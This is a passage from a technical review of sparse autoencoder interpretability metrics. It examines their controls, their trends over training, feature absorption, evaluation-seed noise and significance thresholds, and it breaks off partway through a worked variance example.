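Here Δ_add is the average change in whether any latent matched to the new attribute is on, and Δ_rem is the same average for the old attribute. Suppose the latents for "spotted" turn on in 50% of pairs and off in 5%, so Δ_add is 0.45. If the latents for "solid" turn off in 40% of pairs and on in 10%, Δ_rem is −0.30. The score is then 0.45 − (−0.30) = 0.75. For everyday scenes, the researchers only removed objects, so Δ_add is zero.

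To test the metrics, Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. These are the results for CLIP:

| Metric | What it measures | Result for the controls |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Match between latents and labels | Clearly lower on both datasets |
| TAPAScore | Response to a change in one attribute | Near zero on both datasets |
| Monosemanticity score | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Little change on either dataset |
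| Feature monosemanticity score | How well latents predict attributes | Little change for birds, but a drop for everyday scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay similar in the SAE's latents | Lower for random activations, but higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones |

CKNNA probably rises because random projections preserve distances fairly well. An untrained SAE can keep similar images close together without learning any concepts, so the metric is measuring preserved similarity, which has little to do with interpretability.

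Klotz and colleagues designed the two metrics that pass on both datasets, and they designed them around these labels. They also acknowledge that the two monosemanticity scores are meant to judge single latents, not whole SAEs. Averaging the scores over all latents may be an unfair test. The comparison used image models and fairly small SAEs and didn't include SAEBench's six audited metrics, so the results don't automatically carry over to SAEBench.

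Even the two successful metrics often rank trained SAEs differently. Their scores are positively correlated across architectures and sizes on the bird images, but on everyday scenes the correlation is near zero when MATCHScore can combine latents and negative when it uses only one. For TopK SAEs on birds, MATCHScore rises until the SAE has 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaks early and then falls sharply. Larger SAEs have more latents that could match an attribute by accident, which might explain part of the rise in MATCHScore. Klotz and colleagues found that MATCHScore rises with size even for untrained SAEs, so they subtract the untrained score when they compare sizes.

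### Why labelled concepts are not the model's features

A match between a latent and a label is useful evidence that the SAE found something meaningful, but a missing match is harder to interpret because the model may not use the concept in the form that people labelled. For example, an Othello model could represent each piece as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of as black or white. An SAE that recovered those features perfectly would do badly on a test that labels pieces black or white.

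Labels also determine how finely a concept is divided. In the dog example, the ten latents are better than a single "dog" latent if the model distinguishes breeds, and worse if it doesn't. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that nobody has a complete list of a language model's concepts, and that evidence about whether a latent stands for one concept depends on how finely concepts are divided. Klotz and colleagues likewise say that the quality and detail of the labels limit their scores.

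TAPAScore also leaves out latents that no label covers. The edited bird images involve 45 attributes, and the score uses at most three latents for each, so at most 135 latents can affect it. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, at least 3,961 could be excellent or meaningless without changing the score.

Supervised probes don't solve this problem. Klotz and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each attribute on the original activations, and these classifiers matched the labels much better than the SAEs did. The SAEs may have missed features that the image model uses, or the model may have no single feature for some attributes, so that the classifier has to combine several. Only the first would count against the SAEs, but both would produce the same low score.

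## Improving as the SAE is trained

Chanin's second property is that a metric's score shouldn't keep falling as an SAE trains. Researchers always know how long an SAE has trained, so this test needs no labels, damaged controls or synthetic data.

### Fitting a line to the snapshots

The researcher saves snapshots of an SAE as it trains and scores each one. Scores change quickly at first, as the SAE's weights move away from their random starting values, so the researcher drops the snapshots from this warm-up. They then fit a straight line to the remaining scores against the number of training tokens and check whether it slopes up or down. They fit a separate line for each combination of SAE, metric and setting.

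Chanin did this with four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Two were BatchTopK SAEs and two were Matryoshka SAEs, with k set to 50 or 100. Each trained once, on 1.5 billion tokens. He saved 28 snapshots per SAE, mostly 50 million tokens apart for the first billion and 100 million apart after that, and fitted the lines from 100 million tokens onwards. These are the slopes for TPP, and for SCR on the BatchTopK SAEs, in score per billion tokens.| Latents deleted | TPP, BatchTopK, k = 50 | TPP, BatchTopK, k = 100 | TPP, Matryoshka, k = 50 | TPP, Matryoshka, k = 100 | SCR, BatchTopK, k = 50 | SCR, BatchTopK, k = 100 |
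|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.039 | +0.016 | +0.037 | +0.019 | −0.040 | −0.019 |
| 5 | +0.057 | +0.048 | +0.025 | +0.054 | −0.028 | −0.030 |
| 10 | +0.010 | +0.028 | +0.025 | +0.039 | −0.065 | −0.033 |
| 20 | −0.017 | +0.014 | +0.002 | +0.007 | −0.065 | −0.070 |
| 50 | −0.048 | −0.029 | −0.021 | −0.021 | −0.077 | −0.066 |
| 100 | −0.046 | −0.056 | −0.028 | −0.029 | −0.083 | −0.103 |
| 500 | −0.030 | −0.062 | −0.026 | −0.046 | −0.038 | −0.060 |

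TPP rises for all four SAEs when it deletes 10 or fewer latents, and falls for all four when it deletes 50 or more. SCR falls for both BatchTopK SAEs at every setting, including the standard 10. For the Matryoshka SAEs, SCR falls when it deletes 50 or more latents, but not when it deletes 10.

The SCR decline at 10 deleted latents is fairly large. A slope of −0.065 lowers the score by about 0.09 over 1.4 billion tokens, and two public SAEs for the same layer score only 0.17 and 0.29 at this setting. The decline is also too large to be evaluation noise. Changing the evaluation seed moves the SCR scores of those public SAEs by about 0.008, which would give a slope fitted to two dozen snapshots a standard error of about 0.004. TPP is noisier, and its two slopes of −0.021 at 50 deleted latents could be chance on their own. But Chanin also saw TPP rise at small settings and fall at large ones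 in 12 shorter Matryoshka runs of 300 million tokens each.

At large settings, TPP scores worse the more an SAE trains, but at a setting of 10, which he treats as standard, it scores better with more training. His introduction mentions only the decline. TPP therefore passes this test at its standard setting, and any argument against using it there has to be based on its noise and its results on synthetic data.

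Reconstruction, sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretation and RAVEL's disentangle score rise during training for every SAE in the panel. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores are nearly flat, even though disentangle is their average. An evaluation seed that raises one of them lowers the other by about as much, so their errors mostly cancel in the average. A small rise can then be visible in disentangle but not in either score alone.

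Improvement during SAE training is only weak evidence that a metric is good. Reconstruction improves almost automatically because reconstruction error is part of the training loss, and a count of training tokens always rises, even though it doesn't measure interpretability.

### The first 100 million tokens

SCR and TPP passed an earlier version of this test. In the paper that introduced them, Karvonen and colleagues used improvement during training as a sanity check and found that both scores rose on average. They trained SAEs on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2b and deleted up to 50 latents. On average, the SAEs reached 85% of their final SCR score in the first 10% of training, or 20 million tokens. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs reached 80% of their final TPP score in the same time, while standard SAEs took 31% of training to reach that level.

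These results are compatible with Chanin's because they cover different parts of training. If 10% of training was 20 million tokens, the whole run was about 200 million. Chanin's lines start at 100 million. Karvonen and colleagues scored TPP at 0%, 1%, 10%, 31% and 100% of training, so only their last snapshot falls within the period Chanin studied. A slow decline over the next billion tokens couldn't have appeared in their data.

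A straight line fitted after the warm-up also leaves out the early rise. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 0.30 in the first 100 million tokens and then gradually falls to 0.25 by 1.5 billion. The slope is about −0.036 per billion tokens, even though the finished SAE scores much higher than an untrained one.

Chanin writes that the declines at 500 deleted latents imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The slopes don't support this, because he fitted them after dropping the untrained snapshots. At 10 deleted latents, his control with random weights scored close to zero on both metrics. The slopes imply only that an SAE is better after 100 million tokens than after 1.5 billion, which is still surprising but could be true.

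### Whether more training means better features

The test assumes that training improves the features. But absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, makes them worse while lowering the training loss. In a BatchTopK SAE, the average number of active latents is fixed, so if the "starts with S" latent stays off on the word "short", another latent can be active instead and reduce the reconstruction error. This incentive lasts throughout training, so absorption may keep growing after the SAE has learned the main features.

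SCR should fall if absorption grows during training. Suppose that early in training, one latent fires on most signs that a biography is about a woman. Later, latents for "she", "Mrs" and various first names each absorb part of the gender direction, and the general latent stops firing on those words. Deleting 10 latents then removes less of the gender signal, and SCR falls because the SAE has become worse at isolating gender.

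The SCR results at 10 deleted latents fit this explanation. Scores fall over training for BatchTopK SAEs but not for Matryoshka SAEs, which show less absorption on SAEBench. But Chanin's audit excludes the absorption metric, so it can't show whether absorption grew in the SAEs whose SCR scores fell.

### Training on more and less data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, did measure absorption at different amounts of training data. They trained separate SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activation vectors instead of taking snapshots of a single run. They used four types of SAE on three language models and kept the width and sparsity setting the same within each comparison. These are the average changes from 5 million to 500 million on Gemma-2-2b, with an asterisk where a paired t-test gave p < 0.05:

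| Score | Standard (12 pairs) | BatchTopK (4 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | +0.005* | +0.007* |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | +0.018* | −0.022 |
| Absorption score (higher is better) | −0.098* | −0.032 |
| Automated interpretation | +0.020* | +0.032* |
| SCR, 20 latents deleted | +0.007 | −0.055 |
| TPP, 20 latents deleted | +0.001* | −0.023 |
| RAVEL disentangle | +0.016 | +0.024* |
| Unlearning | +0.009 | +0.060 |

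A hundred times more data improved reconstruction only slightly. Automated interpretation scores improved for both types of SAE, but most of the other scores changed too little or too irregularly to give a clear result. With only four pairs of BatchTopK SAEs, even a fairly large change such as the fall in SCR wasn't significant.

The latents changed much more than the scores. Ghosh and colleagues matched each smaller-data SAE's latents one to one with those of the SAE trained on 500 million vectors. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same latent in that SAE. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, 2% of latents were shared at 5 million vectors, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. So an SAE's latents can still be changing when its scores are nearly flat. The growing overlap doesn't prove that the latents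 are getting closer to the true features, because the reference is only another SAE.

Absorption clearly got worse with more data in standard SAEs. Width doesn't explain this, since the SAEs in each pair have the same number of latents. Width does have its own effect, though. With 500 million vectors and k = 80, BatchTopK SAEs had an absorption score of 0.907 with 16,384 latents and 0.750 with 65,536. Greater sparsity can't fully explain the effect of data either, since the wider standard SAEs' absorption scores fell even though they had more active latents with 500 million vectors than with 5 million.

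The changes from 50 million to 500 million vectors are more relevant to Chanin's slopes, because they leave out the earliest part of training. These are the averages on Gemma-2-2b, calculated for JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs from the individual scores that Ghosh and colleagues report:

| SAE type | Change in absorption score | Change in SCR |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | −0.055 | −0.034 |
| JumpReLU | −0.056 | −0.058 |
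| Matryoshka | +0.008 | −0.004 |
| Standard | −0.030 | +0.003 |

For the first three types, SCR fell where absorption got worse and barely changed where it didn't. Individual SAEs followed the same pattern. On Gemma-2-2b and Qwen3-8B, a larger model from Alibaba, all 12 BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had worse absorption and lower SCR at 500 million vectors than at 50 million. The pattern was less consistent from 5 million to 500 million, with SCR falling in 11 of the 12 and absorption getting worse in nine.

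This is the best evidence that SCR's decline reflects a real defect, but it isn't conclusive. In standard SAEs, absorption got worse but SCR didn't fall, so absorption can't be the whole explanation. The 12 SAEs also aren't independent, since they share training text and test data. And something else about longer training could lower both scores.

It is also unclear whether the SAEs given more data were trained for more steps. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed, used each activation vector once, and put 2,048 vectors in every batch. These can't all be true, because 5 million vectors fill only about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the number of steps differed, the comparison resembles Chanin's snapshots; otherwise, the study measures the effect of more varied data, not of longer training.

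The study also varied which activation vectors the SAEs trained on, replacing random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the vector farthest from those already chosen. With the same amount of data, automated interpretation scores were higher than with random selection in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse and SCR was usually lower.

Part of the difference may come from sparsity. With 16,384 latents, k = 80 and 5 million vectors, the BatchTopK SAE had an L0 of 51 after farthest-point sampling and 80 after random sampling. Farthest-point sampling favours unusually long vectors, so the SAE probably learned a firing threshold that was too high for ordinary ones. Sparser SAEs tend to get higher automated interpretation scores in this study, regardless of the sampling method.

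### When a decline counts against a metric

A score that falls during training is strong evidence against a metric when the same setting also ranks SAEs backwards on synthetic data. With 50 or more deleted latents, SCR falls during training for all four of Chanin's SAEs, and it tends to give better SAEs lower scores on synthetic data. Users have no good reason to choose such a setting, regardless of how training affects absorption.

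TPP with 50 or more deleted latents is harder to judge. Absorption probably doesn't explain its decline, because TPP also falls for Matryoshka SAEs, whose absorption scores rose slightly with more data. Training may instead concentrate each class in fewer latents. The first few deletions would then have a larger effect, raising TPP when few latents are deleted, while further deletions would mostly damage the probes for other classes. In that case, the SAE is improving and the drop in TPP with many deletions is misleading. Results on synthetic data are inconclusive, because TPP with 500 deletions correlates positively with GT-MCC and negatively with GT-F1.

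The decline in SCR with 10 deleted latents isn't enough to reject the metric. SCR correlates positively with ground truth at this setting on synthetic SAEs, and it falls only for the BatchTopK SAEs, where growing absorption is plausible. Chanin has released his snapshots, so a researcher could use them to check whether absorption grows as SCR falls.

A more decisive check would use synthetic data. Chanin's synthetic tests compare SAEs at the end of training, but a researcher could save snapshots of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs as they train, then plot GT-MCC, GT-F1 and the proxy metrics against the number of training vectors. If SCR falls while recovery improves, SCR is wrong, but if both fall, the features are getting worse and the assumption that training improves them is wrong. The runs should continue well past the 200 million vectors that Chanin used for each synthetic SAE, because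 the decline on Gemma-2-2b was gradual. These longer runs would still take little compute, because SAEs train quickly on synthetic data.

The researcher would need both ground-truth measures, GT-MCC and F1, because absorption affects them differently. Suppose a specific latent's decoder direction becomes an equal mix of its own feature and the general feature above it. If the two features are perpendicular, the latent's cosine similarity with its own feature drops from 1 to 0.71, which lowers GT-MCC. The general latent's decoder direction can stay perfect, but the latent misses many inputs it should fire on. If it should fire on 100 inputs but fires on only 20 of them, and on no others, its F1 is 0.33.

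Average scores could still hide the problem, because rare features may be improving while absorption harms common ones. The synthetic features come in known hierarchies, so the researcher can plot general and specific features separately. SCR's synthetic tasks mostly use common features, so the scores for those features are the relevant comparison for SCR's decline.

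## Giving the same score when only the evaluation seed changes

Researchers need to know how much a score varies by chance to tell whether it really fell during training. Chanin measured this reseed noise by scoring fixed SAEs several times with different evaluation seeds. Because each SAE stays the same, any spread in its scores comes from the metric.

Karvonen and colleagues required SAEBench metrics to be reproducible and deterministic. A program with a fixed seed meets this requirement because it makes the same random choices on every run. But any other seed would have been just as good, so fixing the seed only hides the noise. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that some SAEBench scores are fairly noisy because the suite has few labelled concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly complained about the scatter in published SCR, TPP and sparse probing scores. Those scores come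 from many different SAEs, so their scatter mixes evaluation noise with variation from training.

### What the seed changes

An evaluation seed can affect a score in four ways:

- It determines which texts the metric uses for training and testing.
- It affects how the probes turn out. SCR and TPP train their probes on small batches of texts, so the order of the texts makes a difference. RAVEL trains a mask instead of a probe, and the same applies to it.
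- It determines which 1,000 latents automated interpretation tests. In an SAE with 65,536 latents, this is about 1.5% of them.
- It can change what the language models write. GPT-4o mini may describe a latent differently on a second run, or change its mind about whether a text fits the description.

By a rough calculation, the choice of test texts explains only a small part of the 0.009 noise that Chanin measured for sparse probing with one latent on a large SAE. If a probe is right 72% of the time, its accuracy on a task's 1,000 test texts has a standard deviation of √(0.72 × 0.28/1000) ≈ 0.014, and averaging over 35 independent tasks reduces this to 0.0024. One likely source of the remaining noise is the choice of latent. If two latents are almost equally good at detecting French, a new sample of training texts can change which one the probe uses. With five latents, the probe will probably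 include both, and the measured noise is only 0.003.

### Five runs on each of four SAEs

Chanin scored four public SAEs with five seeds each. Two come from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They cover layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and have 65,536 and 16,384 latents (65k and 16k). The other two, one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama-3.1-8B, have about 32,000 latents each. SAEBench can save a model's activations and reuse them in later runs, so he turned this off to make the runs independent. He ran RAVEL only on the Gemma SAEs because SAEBench's version works only with Gemma-2-2b. The experiment took about 40 hours on a high-end GPU and cost about $30 in language model fees.

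These are the results for the 65k Gemma SAE. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average score.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% |
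| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% |

The noise in sae-probes is very low, and its number of tasks only partly explains this. It has about three times as many tasks as sparse probing, which should reduce the noise by a factor of about 1.8, but at k = 1 its standard deviation is 0.001, a ninth of sparse probing's. Cross-validation may make its probes steadier. The seed may also affect less of the evaluation in sae-probes than in the other metrics, in which case the comparison makes sae-probes look more reliable than it is.

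### Separating the judge from the sample of latents

In automated interpretation, the seed changes both the latents and the language models' answers. To separate these sources of noise, Chanin repeated the test with the same 1,000 latents every time. The standard deviation on the 65k SAE fell from 0.004 to 0.002. Independent sources of noise add up as variances, so the sampling of latents accounts for

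(0.004² − 0.002²)/0.004² = 75%

of the variance. Chanin attributes the rest to the language model judge. It probably also includes noise from the test texts, unless he kept those the same too.

The 75% is a very rough estimate. When the latents were fixed, the standard deviation stayed at 0.003 on the 16k SAE, fell from 0.003 to 0.002 on GPT-2, and fell from 0.004 to 0.003 on Llama. Averaged over all four SAEs, sampling latents accounts for roughly half of the variance, but five runs per SAE are too few to be sure of that.

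Fixing the latents makes a score more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. On the two Gemma SAEs, the fixed latents scored 0.007 and 0.009 higher on average than the random ones, perhaps because the fixed sample contained more latents that are easy to describe. Because every run uses the same latents, the user can't see this kind of luck, which would show up as noise between runs if the latents were random.

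It also won't cancel when someone compares two SAEs, because latent number 17 in one SAE is usually unrelated to latent number 17 in another. Chanin suggests choosing latents in a reproducible way that carries over between training runs, which could solve this problem. Testing more latents would also help, but would cost more in language model fees.

### Why a percentage can mislead

The standard deviation of TPP scores is 0.010 with either 10 or 500 deleted latents. That is 39% of the average score with 10 and 2.8% with 500, because the average rises from 0.025 to 0.345.

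The coefficient of variation is useful for quantities such as weight, where zero means there is none. Zero accuracy doesn't mean that, because guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task already gives 0.5. If we measure sparse probing at k = 1 from that baseline, the average drops from 0.722 to 0.222 and the coefficient of variation rises from 1.2% to about 4%. That is almost the same as for SCR with 10 deleted latents, although the noise in sparse probing hasn't changed.

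The coefficient of variation becomes meaningless when the average is close to zero. Chanin's SAE with a shuffled decoder had an average SCR of −0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.039, which gives a coefficient of about −2,000%.

For someone choosing between SAEs, the noise matters relative to the difference in scores. TPP with 10 deleted latents does badly by this measure too, because its scores are so low that the differences between SAEs are usually small.

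### The smallest difference that two single scores must show

Suppose a researcher scores two SAEs once each and wants to know whether the difference between the scores could be noise. Chanin derives a threshold for this in three steps:

1. Each score has noise with standard deviation σ. If the noise is independent, the variances add, so the difference between the scores has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2.
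2. If σ were known and the noise were normally distributed, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than 1.96 × σ√2 ≈ 2.77σ only 5% of the time.
3. But σ isn't known. The researcher has only an estimate, s, from five runs, and the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6s to 2.9s. To allow for this, Student's t distribution replaces 1.96 with a larger number, which for five runs (4 degrees of freedom) is 2.776.

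The smallest reliable difference is therefore

t(0.025, 4) × s × √2 = 2.776 × 1.414 × s ≈ 3.93s

For example, suppose a researcher scored each of the two Gemma SAEs once and happened to get exactly their five-run averages. The thresholds use the noise from the 65k SAE.

| Score | 65k SAE | 16k SAE | Difference | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.287 | 0.113 | 0.031 |
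| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.871 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.820 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.756 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.302 | 0.049 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0.039 |

SCR with 10 deleted latents passes easily. Its standard deviation is 0.008, so the threshold is 3.93 × 0.008 ≈ 0.031, and the difference between the two SAEs' scores is more than three times as large. For sae-probes, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.002 ≈ 0.008, and the difference is 0.006. Although sae-probes has much less noise, it fails here because it gives the two SAEs nearly the same score.

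TPP's threshold of 0.039 is higher than the 65k SAE's score of 0.025. With one evaluation seed per SAE, a researcher couldn't reliably tell this SAE from one that scored zero.

Chanin describes both probing metrics, automated interpretation and RAVEL's disentangle score as reliable with one seed for almost any plausible comparison. That is too strong a claim for sparse probing at k = 1, the setting Karvonen and colleagues focus on. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of only 0.029 between a fully trained SAE and one with a frozen random decoder, which is below the metric's threshold of 0.035. With noise like the 65k SAE's, one run of each might not reveal the difference.

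A difference above the threshold may still be noise. Among ten equally good SAEs, about two of the 45 possible pairs would exceed the threshold by chance. A real difference can also fall below the threshold. If the true difference equals the threshold, a single comparison will detect it only about half the time.

The formula may be too strict when a researcher scores both SAEs with the same seed, as is natural in SAEBench. An unusually difficult set of test texts would then lower both scores, so some of the noise would cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two SAEs' errors had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the threshold would fall from 3.93s to about 2.78s. Chanin doesn't report this correlation, but he could calculate it from his results because he used the same five seeds for every SAE.

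### Averaging over several seeds

If a researcher averages each SAE's score over S seeds and estimates s from these same runs, there are 2S − 2 degrees of freedom, and the threshold becomes

t(0.025, 2S − 2) × s × √(2/S)

For three seeds, this gives 2.776 × 0.816 × s ≈ 2.27s. For five, it gives 2.306 × 0.632 × s ≈ 1.46s. Chanin states this formula correctly but gives the results as roughly 1.6s and 1.0s. Omitting the √2 produces those values, so this was probably a calculation error. Anyone who uses them will accept differences about 30% smaller than the formula allows.

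The error is large enough to change a conclusion. With 500 deleted latents, SCR has a standard deviation of 0.022 on the 65k SAE. For three seeds, the correct threshold is 0.050, while Chanin's figure gives 0.035. The 0.049 difference between the Gemma SAEs would exceed only the incorrect threshold.

A researcher who takes s from Chanin's tables should keep t at 2.776, because that s comes from five runs. This raises the threshold for five seeds per SAE from 1.46s to about 1.76s.

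The same reasoning applies when the numbers of seeds differ. To check his setup, Chanin compared his five-run averages for the 16k SAE with the results that SAEBench's developers had published. He writes that every difference is well within one standard deviation, but this isn't true of all of them. The automated interpretation scores differ by 0.008, for example, and the standard deviation is 0.003. If the published score comes from a single run, the right threshold is

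2.776 × 0.003 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.009

The difference is therefore still small enough to be noise, but only just.

Halving the threshold takes about four times as many runs. To detect a difference of 0.01 in SCR with 500 deleted latents, a researcher would need nearly 40 seeds per SAE. At the 20 to 40 minutes per run that Chanin reports, comparing two SAEs would take roughly 25 to 50 hours on a high-end GPU. Few researchers would spend that long on this setting, because it also ranks synthetic SAEs backwards.

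### How RAVEL's average hides noise in its parts

RAVEL's disentangle score is one of the steadiest in the audit because the errors in its two parts mostly cancel. The measured noise shows how closely. On the 65k SAE, the cause score has a standard deviation of 0.019 and the isolation score has one of 0.018. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of

√(0.019² + 0.018²)/2 ≈ 0.013

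The measured value is 0.001, so the correlation between the two errors must be very close to −1, though Chanin doesn't comment on this. The 16k SAE shows the same pattern less strongly. Its standard deviations are 0.008 and 0.011, and if the errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.007. The measured value is 0.003, which implies a correlation of about −0.85.

A likely reason is that RAVEL trains a single mask both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others. A mask that transfers more latents should change the target more often but also do more damage to the other attributes, so masks from different seeds could balance the two goals slightly differently. On the 65k SAE, one seed might give a cause score of 0.695 and an isolation score of 0.718, while another gives 0.657 and 0.754, and both pairs average about 0.706.

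The disentangle score is still useful. If the balance between changing and preserving is arbitrary, we want a score that doesn't depend on it. But someone who plans to use an SAE to edit facts may care more about one than the other. They should look at the cause and isolation scores separately and run several seeds, because the single-seed threshold is 0.075 for cause, compared with 0.004 for disentangle.

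### Noise on one SAE and noise on another

All of the thresholds above depend on the SAE used to measure the noise. These are the standard deviations for all four:

| Score | Gemma, 65k | Gemma, 16k | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
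| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

In Chanin's tables, SCR with 500 deleted latents is more than eight times as noisy on GPT-2 as on Llama, and TPP with 50 deleted latents shows a similar gap between the 16k Gemma SAE and Llama. Yet he writes that the noise varies between SAEs by up to about a factor of two, and gives SCR with 10 deleted latents as an example. An eightfold gap is very unlikely to be chance, but a twofold gap could easily be, since two equal levels of noise, each estimated from five runs, will appear to differ by at least a factor of two about a fifth of the time.

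For SCR with 500 deleted latents, the single-seed threshold is therefore about 0.24 on GPT-2 and 0.03 on Llama. The 65k Gemma SAE's threshold of 0.086 would be far too lenient for GPT-2 and too strict for Llama. Chanin recommends recalculating the threshold from the SAE's own noise when precision matters. For SCR and TPP, it seems safer to recalculate it every time.

A difference that passes the right threshold shows that two particular SAEs get different scores, but not that one architecture is better, because training both again from new seeds could reverse the result.

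Low noise also doesn't mean that a metric measures the right thing. sae-probes gave the SAE with a shuffled decoder almost the same undeserved score across seeds, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. Two steady metrics can also disagree. At k = 1, sae-probes gives both Gemma SAEs an average of 0.763, while sparse probing gives them 0.722 and 0.756, a gap more than three times the five-seed threshold. Running more seeds would only confirm the disagreement, because the metrics use different concepts and procedures, which don't change with the seed.

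## Separating better SAEs from worse ones

Two SAEs of the same variant trained from different seeds get slightly different scores. A researcher can therefore conclude that one variant is better than another only if their scores differ by more than both the metric's noise and the variation between seeds. Chanin looked for such differences in two panels, one with four very different SAEs and one with four similar variants.

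### Spread between SAEs and jitter within them

The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, compares the differences between variants with the small jumps in each variant's score from one snapshot to the next. Chanin calculates it in four steps:

1. Score every snapshot taken after the first 100 million training tokens.
2. Average each variant's scores, and take the standard deviation of these averages. This is the signal.
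3. Fit a quadratic curve to each variant's scores over training and subtract it. The remainder is the jitter.
4. Divide the signal by the standard deviation of the jitter, pooled over the variants.

The fitted curve in step 3 keeps steady improvement during training from counting as noise. Suppose four variants average 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76, which gives a signal of 0.026. If the jitter is 0.005, the SNR is about 5. If each variant's score also rises steadily by 0.10 during training, then without the fitted curve, the rise would add about 0.03 to the noise and the SNR would fall below 1, even though the variants stay the same distance apart.

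Unlike reseed noise, jitter includes changes in the SAE itself between snapshots. Chanin argues that this makes jitter a lower bound on the metric's noise, but real changes in the SAE would make jitter overestimate that noise. Jitter would underestimate it only if the snapshots shared an evaluation seed, so that part of the evaluation noise was the same in all of them.

### Four very different SAEs

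The first panel consists of the two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs that Chanin trained on 1.5 billion tokens. These are the results:

| Score | SNR |
|---|---|
| Squared error and explained variance | 14.2 |
| KL divergence | 10.4 |
| Loss recovered | 8.4 |
| sae-probes | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing | 4.2 at k = 1, 2.8 at k = 10 |
| SCR, 2–20 latents deleted | 3.5–3.9 |
| TPP, 50 or 100 latents deleted | 3.0–3.9 |
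| RAVEL disentangle | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretation | 1.8 |
| SCR, 50 or more latents deleted | 1.5 |
| TPP, 5, 10 or 500 latents deleted | 1.1–1.6 |
| RAVEL cause | 1.0 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.7 |

Chanin regards an SNR of 2 or more as comfortably stable. For the scores below 2, he writes that picking a winner from one snapshot is roughly a coin flip. That is too pessimistic for a choice between two SAEs. If the variants' averages and the jitter are both normally distributed, one snapshot of each SAE will rank a typical pair in the same order as their averages with probability

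1/2 + arctan(SNR)/π

This gives 75% for an SNR of 1, 84% for 1.8 and 95% for 6. Picking the best of all four SAEs is harder.

A metric can have a high SNR and still rank SAEs wrongly. TPP separates these SAEs best with 50 or 100 deleted latents, but its scores fall during training at those settings. SCR with 10 deleted latents separates them better than automated interpretation or RAVEL's disentangle score, even though Chanin recommends those two and advises against SCR. SCR's SNR at this setting is therefore no reason to avoid it. This panel's evidence against SCR is that its scores fell as the two BatchTopK SAEs trained.

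Sparsity may also explain some of the high values. Two of the SAEs have k = 50 and the other two have k = 100, and an SAE that can use twice as many latents will nearly always reconstruct better. L0 itself would have a very high SNR here, even though it doesn't measure whether the latents match features. A panel of SAEs with the same L0 would be a better test.

### Four similar SAEs

Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ much less than these, so Chanin built a harder panel from four variants of the Matryoshka SAE. An ordinary Matryoshka SAE has nested sets of latents with fixed sizes. Here, the training procedure instead draws n set sizes at random at every step, between 64 and the full 32,768, with every doubling of size equally likely. The variants have n = 1, 2, 3 or 4 and are otherwise the same, with k = 100.

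He trained each variant from three training seeds, on 300 million tokens per run. After he dropped the earliest snapshots, nine remained for each of the 12 runs, which gives 108 scores per metric. He then split the variance of these scores into three parts:

- V_variant is the variance of the four variants' overall averages.
- V_seed is the variance between training runs of the same variant, averaged over the variants.
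- V_snap is the variance between snapshots of the same run, averaged over the runs.

The between-variant share is V_variant divided by the sum of all three. Here is a smaller example with two variants, two training seeds and two snapshots, with scores in percent:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 70, 72 | 74, 76 | 73 |
| Variant B | 76, 78 | 80, 82 | 79 |

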